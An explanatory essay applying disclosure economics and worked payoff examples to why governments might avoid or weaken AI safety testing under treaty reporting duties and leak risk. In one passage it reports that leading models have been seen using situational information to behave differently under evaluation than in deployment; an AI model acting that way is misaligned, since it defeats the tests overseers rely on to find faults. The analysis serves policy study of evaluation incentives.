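# Why a state might choose not to run AI safety tests

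## What does it mean for a state to avoid testing an AI system?

Several governments have set up testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluate AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their tests can find faults in time for someone to fix them. They can also produce information that a government would rather not hold, because another state may demand to see it or an official may leak it. Economists, lawyers and public health researchers have studied how people, firms and governments treat such information, and one response is to avoid acquiring it. Whether states respond this way to AI is a newer question, and it is hard to study because a test that nobody ran leaves little evidence.

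Suppose a ministry could test how well a new language model, built by a company in its own country, can carry out cyberattacks. The ministry has staff who know how to run the test, and the company will give them access. But a treaty lets a partner government ask for any test results the ministry holds, and perhaps twenty officials would see the report, any of whom could pass it to a journalist. If the model turns out to be good at cyberattacks, the partner may press for limits on exporting the model, and the ministry will have to explain why it was about to allow the release. If the ministry doesn't run the test, there will be no results for the partner to request or an official to leak.

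The ministry is considering a safety test, also called an evaluation, which is a planned examination of an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An adverse result is one that would make others trust the system, or the state responsible for it, less. Exposure occurs when a result reaches others against the holder's wishes, through a demand or a leak. A ministry that turns down the test for fear of exposure is practising strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to acquire information it could get, because having that information would be harmful to it.

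Cyberattacks are a realistic choice here. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities on which more than 100 conference participants could comment, gives a substantial ability to assist cyberattacks as an example of what may count as an unacceptable risk. It also says that a result that crosses a risk threshold requires a specific action, such as added safeguards. An adverse result can therefore burden the ministry even if nobody outside learns of it, because the ministry may have to act on it.

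### Four explanations for a missing test

An outside observer sees only that no test result has appeared, which could happen for several reasons. The state may be unable to test because it lacks staff, secure computers or access to the model. It may be able to test but prefer to spend the money elsewhere, perhaps because it thinks the model is too weak to matter. It may have tested the model, got a bad result and concealed it. Or it may be avoiding the test because of what the test might find, which is the only one of these cases that counts as strategic ignorance.

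Research on individuals has run into the same difficulty. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of work on people who decline useful information, counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free. The review gives the example of an expensive medical test. Someone who skips it may want to save money, may prefer not to know the result, or both, and may use the price to hide the second motive from others or from himself. A ministry can give the same excuse, since no budget covers every test.

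Experimenters can rule out cost as an excuse for avoiding a test by changing the price. In one study in the review, Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two herpes viruses. Five percent of them gave up $10 rather than learn their result for the first virus, and 16 percent did so for the second, which most of them thought more serious. These people were plainly not avoiding their results to save money. A ministry can't be put through the same experiment, but the same reasoning suggests asking whether it would run a test if someone offered it free, and whether it would do so if the result were sure to have no consequences outside the ministry.

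| Why no result has appeared | Does the ministry hold a result? | If someone offered the test free | If nobody outside could learn or use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot test | No | It accepts, if the offer brings the missing staff or access | Nothing changes |
| It thinks the test not worth the cost | No | It accepts | Nothing changes |
| It has tested and conceals the result | Yes | It has no need of the offer | Nothing changes |
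| It avoids the test for fear of the result | No | It declines | It tests |

In practice, states have mixed motives for not testing. A ministry that half-believes a test is too expensive may stop looking for the money once it remembers the treaty. A government can also cause its own inability to test. If it fears the results and leaves its testing institute without computers, the institute will be unable to test after a year or two.

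The percentages from the herpes study should not be applied to ministries, because much of the avoidance that Golman and colleagues review comes from dread, where the knowledge itself is painful. A ministry that fears exposure has a more calculated motive, which standard economics can explain. In the standard account, information is valuable only if it improves decisions, and a party should never actively avoid it unless ignorance brings a strategic advantage.

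### Who can test, and how a government stays uninformed

Whether "the state" has tested a model depends on whose tests count. Developers test their own models before release, and outside evaluators also run experiments on them; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on both. Tests by testing institutes could count too, and staff from institutes in the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* as individuals. A military or intelligence agency can test in secret. A foreign institute can test the model once it is on sale, and the home government then can't control who receives the result.

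One part of a state can therefore know something that another part does not. If an intelligence agency has found a fault and told nobody, the ministry honestly does not know about it, but a treaty partner would regard the state as a whole as concealing it. If only the developer knows, the whole government may be unaware of it.

A government can avoid testing an AI system without forbidding tests, by narrowing their scope. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists ways in which evaluation fails: the tests omit relevant abilities, cover too narrow a range of conditions, or examine components separately when the behaviour that matters emerges from their combination. The paper presents these as errors, but a government could choose any of them deliberately. For example, it could test a model only as a chatbot, even though the model may pose different risks once someone connects it to more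 powerful tools.

A state can also avoid meaningful testing by choosing weak tests, or by leaving the choice to a party that prefers them. The *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. A government that relies on a developer's figures can expect some of them to make the model look safer than it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both developers and outside evaluators have begun to see leading models use information about their own situation, which allows a model to give different outputs under evaluation and in deployment. Tests that a model can easily recognise as tests are therefore poor at finding faults, and a government that hopes not to find any may prefer them.

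A government can also withhold money for testing or arrange not to receive the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators might review AI developers, describes a range of options for informing the public, from detailed, continuing reports to not disclosing that the review took place. It assumes that relevant staff at the developer see the full findings. A government could use the same design but ask the company only for a certificate, leaving the full findings with the developer.

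To serve its purpose, the ministry needs the test result not to exist, or to exist beyond its reach, because a treaty partner can demand an unread report as easily as a read one. Not looking at a result may spare an individual some fear, though. In a survey that Golman and colleagues cite, of people at high risk of HIV, 18 percent of those who had been tested never went back for the result.

None of these methods proves a motive. Narrow tests and thin budgets are also what haste and thrift produce.

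### What others can infer from silence

Strategic ignorance may defeat itself, because a suspicious partner could take a missing result for a bad one. Economists worked out when that inference holds by studying sellers. Suppose three sellers each have a machine, and everyone knows that the machines are worth 90, 60 and 30. Only the sellers know which is which, and each can prove his machine's value for free. If all three stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60, so the seller of the best machine gains by proving that it is worth 90. Buyers then know that a silent seller has either the 60 or the 30, and they offer 45, so the seller of the middle machine proves his value too. Buyers conclude that the last silent seller's machine is worth 30. In this process, called unravelling, people come to treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst-placed parties disclose.

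The general result appears in two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, which credits Grossman with essentially the same argument. Milgrom's salesman holds several pieces of data about his product. He may report them vaguely or withhold them, but he may not report falsely. He never settles for an estimate below what his data would support, since he could always reveal everything. A buyer who understands his motives is not fooled on average. If the estimates are right on average and none is too low, none can be too high either, so the salesman ends up disclosing everything that bears on the purchase. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

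Milgrom says the proof requires a buyer who can check both the data and the salesman's claim that "I have reported everything I know." He mentions the case where nobody can verify how much data the salesman has as a promising one to study, but does not explore it. This is the usual case for AI tests, because a treaty partner can read a test report but cannot easily establish that no report exists.

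Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes his objection to unravelling as the point that a party may have no evidence, and that a party with evidence can pretend to have none. Outsiders then can't tell whether a silent party has evidence, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes.

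A change to the sellers' example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each machine is equally likely to be worth 90, 60 or 30, each seller has an even chance of having had his machine inspected, and buyers cannot tell who has. Sellers with proof of 90 or 60 still show it. A silent seller either never had an inspection, in which case his machine is worth 60 on average, or knows that it is worth 30. The first case is three times as likely as the second, so buyers pay 52.5 to any silent seller, including one who knows his machine is worth 30. If nine sellers in ten had had inspections, buyers would pay a silent seller only 37.5. Similarly, a silent ministry gets more benefit of the doubt when few states test, and each state that starts testing makes the silence of the rest look a little worse.

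It also matters whether outsiders can find out that a test took place. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, assumes that investors learn with some probability whether a firm has received information, and finds that the firm withholds less as that probability rises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions a contract term that would similarly let outsiders know a review had taken place. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the purpose and dates of the review would still become public, so nobody could take the developer's silence to mean that there had been no review.

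Buyers in the laboratory are less suspicious than the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had people play a simple sender-receiver game, and the senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. The title of Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* states the lesson for consumers. The experiment is weak evidence about treaty partners, because a foreign ministry with analysts is probably harder to mislead than a participant in an experiment.

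Dye's argument explains how a state can get away with concealment, but not why it would avoid the test. In his model, ignorance is a matter of luck. Only later work, including *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) and *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), makes gathering the information a choice. A seller in the example above who could secretly get a free inspection ought to take it. He would show a good result and hide a bad one, and could expect 67.5 on average, against 52.5 if he stayed uninformed. The ministry is in a different position because it cannot be sure of hiding a bad result. The advantage of testing shrinks as exposure becomes more likely, and in models of mandatory disclosure it disappears under certain conditions.

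All of this theory is borrowed from other fields. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says there is a lot of room for game-theoretic models of AI evaluation, and that one important task still to be done is applying the existing economics of monitoring and testing. It adds that evaluating AI may differ in some ways from evaluating other things.

### A duty to report and a duty to test

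Treaty language about "sharing safety results" can leave unclear whether a party must run tests or only disclose the results it has. A duty to report covers only disclosure and does not by itself oblige anyone to test. A duty to test requires a party to carry out specified tests, whether or not it must disclose the results.

If a treaty requires a government only to report test results, the government can comply fully by testing nothing and sending nothing. It would breach the treaty by concealing results but not by having none, so the duty may make ignorance more attractive than it was before. If the treaty requires only testing, the government must run the tests but may keep the results secret, and the remaining danger is a leak. If the treaty requires both, a government that wants to stay uninformed has to rely on narrow scope and easy tests, so the treaty's effect depends heavily on how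 precisely it specifies the tests.

Reporting duties also have exceptions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that would let a developer redact findings that are security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive, but not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The rule is clear enough for a company with an embarrassing result, but it would be harder to apply to the ministry, because a finding that a model can break into computer networks is both unfavourable and security-sensitive.

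### What ignorance costs

Without testing, faults can go unnoticed and unrepaired. The model's ability to attack networks is the same whether or not the ministry has measured it, and without a test the first people to discover it may be those who want to use it. Golman and colleagues make a similar point about HIV, noting that a person who is never tested goes without treatment and may infect others. The ministry's choice can likewise harm both its own country and others. Song and colleagues observe that no country benefits when AI incidents occur, which gives even a secretive government some reason to test.

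Testing a model does not fix it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that officials can misunderstand an accurate result or let other priorities override it. A ministry that doesn't test a model loses the chance to hold it back until the company fixes any problems, though this matters little if the ministry would have released the model regardless.

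## Why can a duty to report results make it rational not to test?

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) asked when sellers will test the quality of their own products and tell buyers the result. They found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical. Testing is free in their model, so cost can't be the reason. *Covert learning and disclosure* describes the seller in this model as having only two options. He can run a test that fully reveals the quality and gives him proof of it, or he can learn nothing, in which case he can't prove that he knows nothing.

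Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a machine is equally likely to be worth 90, 60 or 30, but the seller doesn't know its value. He can test it for free without buyers noticing, and no law requires him to report the result. If buyers assumed that a silent seller hadn't tested, they would offer him the average, 60. He would then do better by testing in secret, because he could prove a value of 90 and keep quiet about anything lower, which would earn him 70 on average. Buyers can work this out too, so they expect every seller to test, and unravelling brings the price of a silent seller's machine down to 30. A seller who hasn't tested also gets 30, but he can expect 60 if he tests, so he does.

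Now suppose the law requires sellers to report every result, and buyers are sure that sellers obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay him 60. If he tests, he gets 90, 60 or 30 with equal chances, which also averages 60. He gains nothing on average from testing, so a small fee or a dislike of gambling is enough to deter him.

A duty to report results removes both of a party's reasons to test. It can no longer hide a bad result, and it no longer needs a good one to escape suspicion. For a government under a treaty, the second change may matter as much as the first, because the government can use the treaty to explain respectably why it has nothing to report.

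Without a duty to report results, buyers' suspicion still leads sellers to test when tests cost a little. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who starts out uninformed and can pay for a test whose result he may withhold. In equilibrium, if the seller discloses no result, buyers give the asset the lowest value that the available tests allow. If buyers were any less pessimistic, a seller could profit by secretly switching to a test that let him hide more. According to *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, nearly all sellers in that model take a test as its cost approaches zero.

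Letting outsiders see whether a test took place can discourage testing, just as a duty to report results can. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* compares secret testing with testing that the other side can observe. The seller in its model would like to promise not to test, but if testing is secret and cheap enough, buyers know she would test anyway. If buyers can see whether she has tested, the promise becomes believable, and there is an equilibrium in which she learns nothing. Buyers never do worse under secret testing than under observable testing. Dye's finding that firms withhold less when investors can tell who has information is consistent with this, because it only concerns what firms do with information they already have.

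### Why a duty reduces testing without always ending it

The idea that a duty to disclose might discourage people from finding things out predates the formal models. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in the working paper *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, credit an informal version to Kronman's 1978 work on contract law. They also describe Farrell's model in *Voluntary disclosure* (1985), where information is costly, so some firms never acquire it. Firms in the model keep quiet about bad results when the law lets them, and they may acquire less information when it doesn't. Farrell did not work out which rule leaves society better off.

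The published version, Polinsky and Shavell (2010), does make that comparison. Each firm in the model sells a different product, which has an expected harm, h, to its users. The firm doesn't know h at first but can learn it by paying a cost, k, which differs from firm to firm. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but they don't know the harm from any particular product, whether the firm has measured it, or what measuring it would cost. A firm that learns h can prove it.

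Under mandatory disclosure, buyers assume that a silent firm's product does average harm, E(h). Let π(h) be the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is h. The value of a test to the firm is then

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]),

which is its average profit if it tests and reports, less its profit if it stays ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is positive. A firm that tests could cut its price when the harm turned out high and raise it when the harm turned out low, by just enough to sell the same quantity either way. Its average revenue would match that of an untested firm. But it is free to pick a more profitable price for each result, so it must earn more. Firms whose tests cost less than this gain will test in spite of the duty.

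Under voluntary disclosure, let m be the harm buyers expect from a silent firm. A firm that tests will report its result if h is below m and say nothing otherwise, so the value of a test is

∫₀ᵐ [π(h) − π(m)] f(h) dh,

where f(h) describes how likely each level of harm is. Only good results add anything, because a firm with a bad one can behave as if it had never tested. Buyers arrive at m by averaging over the two kinds of silent firm:

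m = q·E(h) + (1 − q)·E(h | h ≥ m),

where q is the chance that a silent firm hasn't tested. The result is always above E(h), since some silent firms are hiding bad news, but as in Dye's argument it stops short of the worst possible value.

A test is worth more to the firm under this rule than under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that tests can hide a bad result, while buyers suspect a firm that doesn't test of hiding one. The duty to disclose removed these same two motives for testing in the case of the machines. But Polinsky and Shavell's firms also use the information to set their prices, and a duty to disclose doesn't stop them from doing so.

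### When less testing is a loss

A duty to report test results gives buyers better information about the products that firms test, but it may lead firms to test fewer products. Polinsky and Shavell give examples showing that either effect can be larger. In these examples, nine in ten buyers value the product at 5, before subtracting any harm, and the rest value it at 7. The harm is either 4 or 6, and production is free. Half the firms can test for 0.2, and the other half would have to pay 1.

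| | Low harm in 80% of products | Low harm in 25% of products |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, with a duty | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test to the firm, without a duty | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Who tests with a duty | Firms with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Who tests without a duty | Firms with cheap tests | Firms with cheap tests |
| Social welfare with a duty | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| Social welfare without a duty | 0.70 | 0.163 |

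When most products are fairly safe, the same firms test with or without the duty. The duty then only helps, because it stops people who value the product at 5 from unknowingly buying one that does harm of 6. When most products are harmful, the duty ends testing. Nobody finds out which products belong to the safer quarter, and nine in ten buyers avoid all the products. Without the duty, some firms discover that their products are safer and prove it. The gain is small, and Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find an appealing general condition for when one rule is better than the other.

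The extra testing under voluntary disclosure may also be wasteful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from mere foreknowledge. A seller who may hide bad results will spend too much on acquiring information, partly in the hope of a good result to show buyers. Shavell concludes that sellers should have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion depends on the assumption that sellers capture the whole gain from a sale, which gives them the right incentive to acquire information. When demand is linear in their own model, a firm that must disclose captures only half of a test's value to society, and so tests too little.

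Shavell reaches a different conclusion for buyers, who may not look for useful information unless they can keep it to themselves. A mining company won't pay to survey a field if it must tell the owner about any ore before they agree on a price. A government that tests a foreign model before deciding whether to buy it is more like the mining company than the seller.

Matthews and Postlewaite question whether buyers gain from being informed about quality. They find that if the information can arrive only after production decisions, and income effects are negligible, consumers and firms both prefer ignorance when income and quality are complements, meaning that extra money is worth more to someone with a better product. This has little bearing on cyberattacks, but it shows that a rule isn't necessarily bad just because it reduces testing.

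For AI, the most important thing Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out is repair, which may be the best reason to test a system. Their firms can change the price after a bad result but can't make the product safer. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) does allow for repair. In its example, a seller suspects that there is water under her house and could hire a surveyor. If the surveyor finds water, the seller or the eventual buyer can protect the foundations. Bar-Gill and Porat show that voluntary disclosure can be the better rule when the additional investigation it encourages leads sellers to invest more before the sale. The equivalent for AI is a ministry that has a fault fixed before release and never tells anyone about it.

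### What liability changes

Polinsky and Shavell also ask whether the duty matters when firms can be held liable for the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Firms in the model therefore take proper care and never pay, so buyers still bear the harm. All the earlier results hold, including that the duty discourages testing.

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was. Buyers then know they will receive full compensation, so they don't care how risky the product is. A bad test result no longer drives them away, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same amount of testing. Firms still want to know the risk so they can set a price that covers the compensation.

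The equivalent for a state would be a promise to compensate other countries in full for any harm done by its AI systems. If they believed the promise, the state would lose no trust by reporting a fault. But they probably wouldn't believe it for a large enough disaster, and they may not want money. They could also protect themselves if they knew about the fault, for instance by securing their networks against an attack the model can carry out. Polinsky and Shavell consider similar precautions by consumers. These give a firm without liability an added reason to acquire and disclose information, but it still hides sufficiently bad results. Under strict liability, with a defence against careless users, the firm wants to disclose even bad results, because careful users save it money.

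### A worked example for a state

Suppose other governments think a ministry's AI system is safe with probability 0.8, and the ministry knows no more than they do. These numbers are made up. The ministry gains 10 from the other governments' trust if they put the probability of safety at 0.5 or more, and nothing otherwise. A test that is always right costs 0.5. If the system has a fault, finding it lets the ministry avoid harm worth 8, but the other governments react to the reported fault even if the ministry deals with it.

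Under an enforced duty to report, the ministry keeps its 10 if it doesn't test, because its silence shows that it has no result and the others' estimate stays at 0.8. If it tests, it has a 0.8 chance of keeping the 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing it but avoiding the harm. Testing is therefore worth 8 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 9.1, less than the 10 it gets by not testing, so it doesn't test.

Without the duty, the answer depends on how the others read silence, but the ministry tests in either case.

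| Rule, and how others read silence | Ministry tests | Ministry doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced duty: silence means no test | 9.1 | 10 |
| No duty: silence is bad news | 9.1 | 0 |
| No duty: silence is uninformative | 11.1 | 10 |

If others treat silence as bad news, the ministry loses all their trust by not testing its system. If they infer nothing from silence, the ministry can test, keep quiet about any fault and still avoid the harm, for a payoff of 10 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 11.1.

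Each of these readings of silence can be self-sustaining. If the ministry announces every clean result, it stays silent only when it finds a fault, so the others are right to distrust silence. If it tests but never announces anything, the others learn nothing from its silence and are right to keep their estimate of the probability that the system is safe at 0.8. If it announces some clean results, but no more than three in four, a system it says nothing about is still at least as likely to be safe as not.

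The duty therefore does more damage when others distrust silence, because it ends tests whose results they would have seen. When they don't distrust silence, they were learning nothing anyway, and the duty prevents the quiet repair of faults. The ministry may be glad to sign the treaty if others distrust silence, since the duty then raises its payoff from 9.1 to 10. Otherwise, the duty lowers its payoff by 1.1.

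How serious would a fault have to be for the ministry to test under the duty? Write p for the probability that the system is safe, and H for the harm that finding a fault would avoid. As long as p is at least 0.5, testing is better when

H > 10 + 0.5 / (1 − p).

The 10 is the trust the ministry loses by reporting a fault, and the last term is the cost of testing divided by the chance of finding one. With p at 0.8, testing is worthwhile only if H exceeds 12.5. With p at 0.95, H must exceed 20, because the ministry pays for every test but rarely finds a fault. Even if testing were free, H would have to exceed 10.

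H includes only the harm that the ministry cares about. If a fault would do harm worth 30, 25 of it in other countries, a ministry that ignores harm abroad sets H at 5 and doesn't test.

### Why the shape of the payoff matters

The ministry's reluctance to test comes largely from the assumption that trust is worth 10 above a threshold and nothing below it. Other assumptions about the value of trust lead to different decisions, even when the duty to report, the test and the risk of a fault stay the same.

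| What the others' trust is worth | Ministry tests | Ministry doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the probability they give to safety | 9.1 | 8 |
| 10 if they put it at 0.5 or more | 9.1 | 10 |
| 10 only if they put it at 0.95 or more | 9.1 | 0 |

Testing yields 9.1 in every row, because a perfect test leaves the others certain whether the system is safe. The rows differ in the value of not testing. In the first row, the benefit of trust is proportional to the others' belief that the system is safe, so a reported test gains nothing on average. It raises their belief from 0.8 to 1 four times in five and lowers it to 0 the fifth time, for an average of 0.8. The ministry can then compare the cost of the test with the harm it expects to avoid, and it tests. With a threshold at 0.5, a belief of 0.8 is already enough for full trust, and a test can only take that trust away. With a threshold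 at 0.95, an untested system gets no trust, so the ministry tests to prove that the system is safe.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general rule for a party whose results always become public. No test improves the party's position with others if its payoff is concave in their beliefs, meaning that each extra bit of trust is worth less than the one before, but some test always does if the payoff is strictly convex, so that each extra bit is worth more. The rule also applies to reporting duties because a party that must reveal whatever it finds can get the same payoff as one that commits to testing in public, as *Covert learning and disclosure* explains.

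The standard illustration is a prosecutor trying to win a conviction from a judge, who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more, no investigation can improve the prosecutor's chances. If the judge starts at 0.3, an investigation that always found the truth would win a conviction 30 percent of the time, but the best investigation for the prosecutor would win one 60 percent of the time. It would clear some innocent defendants and leave the rest indistinguishable from an equal number of guilty ones, so the judge would think guilt exactly as likely as innocence and convict them all.

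A ministry that others distrust can do the same. Suppose others think its system has a 0.4 chance of being safe, and the threshold is 0.5 as before. The ministry tests even under the duty, because it has no trust to lose. A perfect test gives it a payoff of 8.3. A lenient test that passes every safe system and two-thirds of faulty ones would raise others' estimate to exactly 0.5 after a pass, and the system would have a 0.8 chance of passing. If the lenient test costs the same, it gives the ministry 9.1, although it misses most of the faults.

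The ministry that starts at 0.8 can also benefit from an imperfect test. Suppose the test raises an alarm for every faulty system and for one in four safe ones. After an alarm, the others put the chance that the system is safe at 0.5, which is still high enough for the ministry to report the alarm without losing any trust. It can then treat every system that sets off the alarm as faulty and avoid the harm, for a payoff of 11.1 less the cost of needless repairs. It would have to forgo a follow-up test to separate real faults from false alarms, because it would have to report that result too. The duty therefore rules out testing in the worked example partly because the only available test is perfect. A government with a choice of tests may prefer an imperfect one to none.

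Real treaties and export rules may create either kind of threshold. If a system can be sold unless a reported fault triggers restrictions, reporting a fault carries a steep penalty, so governments have a reason not to test. A rule that opens a foreign market only to systems with proof of safety gives them a reason to test.

### How well states fit the assumptions

The argument so far assumes that a party can prove a good result. An AI test can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but a clean result shows only that the test found nothing. Other governments may also doubt that the AI model behaved normally during the test. *Covert learning and disclosure* treats information as useful only for persuasion, so a party that can't prove anything better than what others already believe gains nothing by learning. But a ministry can also use test results to make repairs, so in the worked example,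 without a duty to report, it would still test, say nothing and collect 11.1. Weak proof therefore removes one reason to test without a duty, but a duty can still discourage testing.

Proof can also be too coarse, in which case a duty to report may lead to better tests. In another example from that paper, the sender starts with a belief of one third that the news is good. The sender's payoff jumps when the receiver's belief reaches two fifths, and jumps by more at four fifths. The only certificate available shows that good news is at least as likely as not. When nobody can observe the testing, the sender gathers just enough evidence to earn the certificate, and the receiver's belief ends up at one half. The sender would prefer a stricter test that raised this belief to four fifths, but can't be trusted to run it. If the receiver took the certificate to mean four fifths, the sender would secretly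 run an easier test to earn it more often. If the sender has to reveal exactly what the test found, an easier test can no longer pass for a stricter one, so the stricter test becomes worth running. A government that begins with too little trust, like this sender and the ministry at 0.4, might test more carefully under a duty than without one.

The argument also holds only if others believe that the duty is obeyed. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has information about its product. They also assume that a private auditor can't, because otherwise an untested firm could hire one to certify that it has no information. They admit some tension between the two assumptions, but reply that the authorities can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A treaty partner normally has no such power over another state's intelligence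 agency. If partners suspect that a silent state has tested in secret, silence no longer protects it, and the situation becomes more like the one without a duty.

Even without a treaty, partners can ask a government directly whether it has tested. Bar-Gill and Porat note that if a seller must answer such a question truthfully, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. A seller therefore has a right to keep quiet only if it is also allowed to lie. A government can refuse to answer on grounds of national security, and because it might do so whatever it had found, its partners learn less from the refusal than they would from a seller's.

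States may also know more than their partners before they test. A ministry has often talked to the developer, and may have heard that an early version did something worrying. Bar-Gill and Porat consider sellers with suspicions of this kind, in cases where the point of investigating is to repair defects. They show that a duty to disclose leads owners of good assets to investigate so that they stand out. Owners of bad assets, who most need to investigate, avoid it so that they blend in.

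The worked example has the same feature in a milder form. Suppose that half the ministries privately put the probability that their systems are safe at 0.95 and half put it at 0.65, while outsiders know only the average, 0.8. Under the duty to report, neither kind tests. Testing would leave a confident ministry worse off by 0.6 and a worried one by 1.2, even though the worried one would expect to avoid seven times as much harm. If confident ministries had a small extra reason to test, outsiders would start to take silence as a sign of a worried ministry. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about firms that start with different beliefs.

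Finally, the sellers in these models face one audience, while a ministry faces treaty partners, rivals, voters and its own companies. In the worked example, the ministry prefers not to test by a margin of only 0.9, so it would test if its parliament imposed a larger penalty than that for releasing an untested system. Audiences may also disagree about which results are bad. A finding that a model is good at cyberattacks might alarm a treaty partner but please the defence ministry at home, giving that ministry a reason to run the test itself, perhaps in an agency that the treaty doesn't cover.

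## What changes when results can leak or the duty is poorly enforced?

So far the ministry has either obeyed an enforced duty to report or been certain it could keep its results secret. Most governments are somewhere in between. They can hide an adverse result, but an official may leak it or a treaty partner may discover it another way. In the worked example, a ministry with no duty to report could get 11.1 by testing in secret and withholding the result, against 10 if it didn't test, but the risk of exposure reduces that advantage.

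Write ℓ for the probability that an adverse result leaks. Assume that other governments otherwise keep their estimate of 0.8 that the system is safe, and that a leaked clean result does no damage. The test finds a fault one time in five. The ministry then avoids harm worth 8, but loses trust worth 10 if the result leaks. A secret test is therefore worth

10 + (0.2 × 8) − 0.5 − (0.2 × 10 × ℓ) = 11.1 − 2ℓ.

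This is more than 10 when ℓ is below 0.55. Other governments may also punish the cover-up. If the ministry loses a further 10 when the cover-up is exposed, the loss from a leak doubles. The secret test is then worth 11.1 − 4ℓ, and the ministry tests only if ℓ is below 0.275.

The risk of a leak can reach these limits even if each official is unlikely to leak. Suppose twenty people read the report and each independently has a 4 percent chance of passing it to a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent, which is just enough to stop the test. With the extra penalty, a chance of about 1.6 percent per reader is enough. Showing the report to only five people would cut the risk to 18 percent at 4 percent each, but then fewer people could help repair the fault.

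Now let F be the extra penalty for exposed concealment. The ministry tests in secret if

ℓ < 5.5 / (10 + F),

where 5.5 is the harm avoided, 8, less the average cost of finding a fault, 2.5. Once it has found a fault, it will own up only if the expected loss from hiding it, ℓ(10 + F), is at least the 10 it loses by reporting. That requires ℓ to be at least 10 / (10 + F), which is always the higher of the two limits. With F at 10, for instance, the ministry stops testing at 0.275 but wouldn't report a fault voluntarily until 0.5. Leaks and penalties therefore stop this ministry from testing before they make it honest. The order reverses only if finding a fault avoids harm worth more than 12.5, which is also the point at which the ministry would test under a perfectly enforced duty.

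### How enforcement affects testing

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a firm that must report its test results but may get away with hiding them. The test can be positive, negative or inconclusive. The firm can't forge a result, but it can hide a negative one and claim to have nothing to report, because buyers can't tell whether it has tested. Whenever the firm reports nothing, an agency examines the product and, if the product is harmful, discovers this with probability ρ. The agency publishes what it finds and fines the firm if it turns out that the firm knew about the harm. According to Dahm and colleagues, the agency can also represent lawsuits, whistle-blowers or journalists, and ρ then depends partly on confidentiality agreements and legal protection for whistle-blowers.

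Let q be the probability that buyers initially give to the product being good, and x the chance that a test gives a clear answer. If buyers expect the firm to test and hide bad results, then after silence and an inspection that finds nothing, they put the probability at

q(1 − x) / [1 − xq − ρ(1 − q)].

With q at 0.4, x at 0.6 and no inspections, this comes to 0.21. Buyers trust the product less than they did at the start because the firm may be hiding something, which Dahm and colleagues call the scepticism effect. If inspections catch a third of harmful products, the figure rises to 0.29, because an inspection that finds nothing is mildly good news (the confidence effect). If buyers thought the firm hadn't tested, or would report honestly, they wouldn't treat its silence as a bad sign, and the same inspection result would raise their estimate to 0.5.

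The last of the three effects, the disincentive effect, makes testing less valuable. A firm that plans to hide bad results has to allow for the fine. Because of the confidence effect, people also trust a silent firm more, so even an honest firm has less to gain from a good result.

The prospect of an outside test can lead a party to replace a good test of its own with someone else's poor one. In the previous section, one ministry tested its system even under an enforced duty, for a payoff of 8.3. It had no trust to lose, because its partners gave the system only a 0.4 chance of being safe. Suppose a foreign institute will now examine any system the ministry hasn't tested, find a third of faults, and tell the ministry in time to repair them. If the ministry doesn't test, there is a 0.8 chance that the institute finds nothing, in which case the partners' estimate rises to 0.5 and the ministry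 gets a payoff of 10. That contributes 8 to its expected payoff, and the harm it avoids when the institute finds a fault adds 1.6. The total of 9.6 is more than the 8.3 it gets by testing, so the ministry drops its own test, which would have caught every fault, and relies on one that misses two-thirds of them.

Dahm and colleagues prove that even when enforcement is too lax to stop firms hiding results, a higher fine or a greater chance of detection always makes testing less attractive. Under somewhat stricter enforcement, firms report some bad results and hide others. Once enforcement makes firms report everything, nobody pays the fine, so raising it further has no effect. A greater chance of detection still discourages testing at that point if profit rises more than proportionally with buyers' trust.

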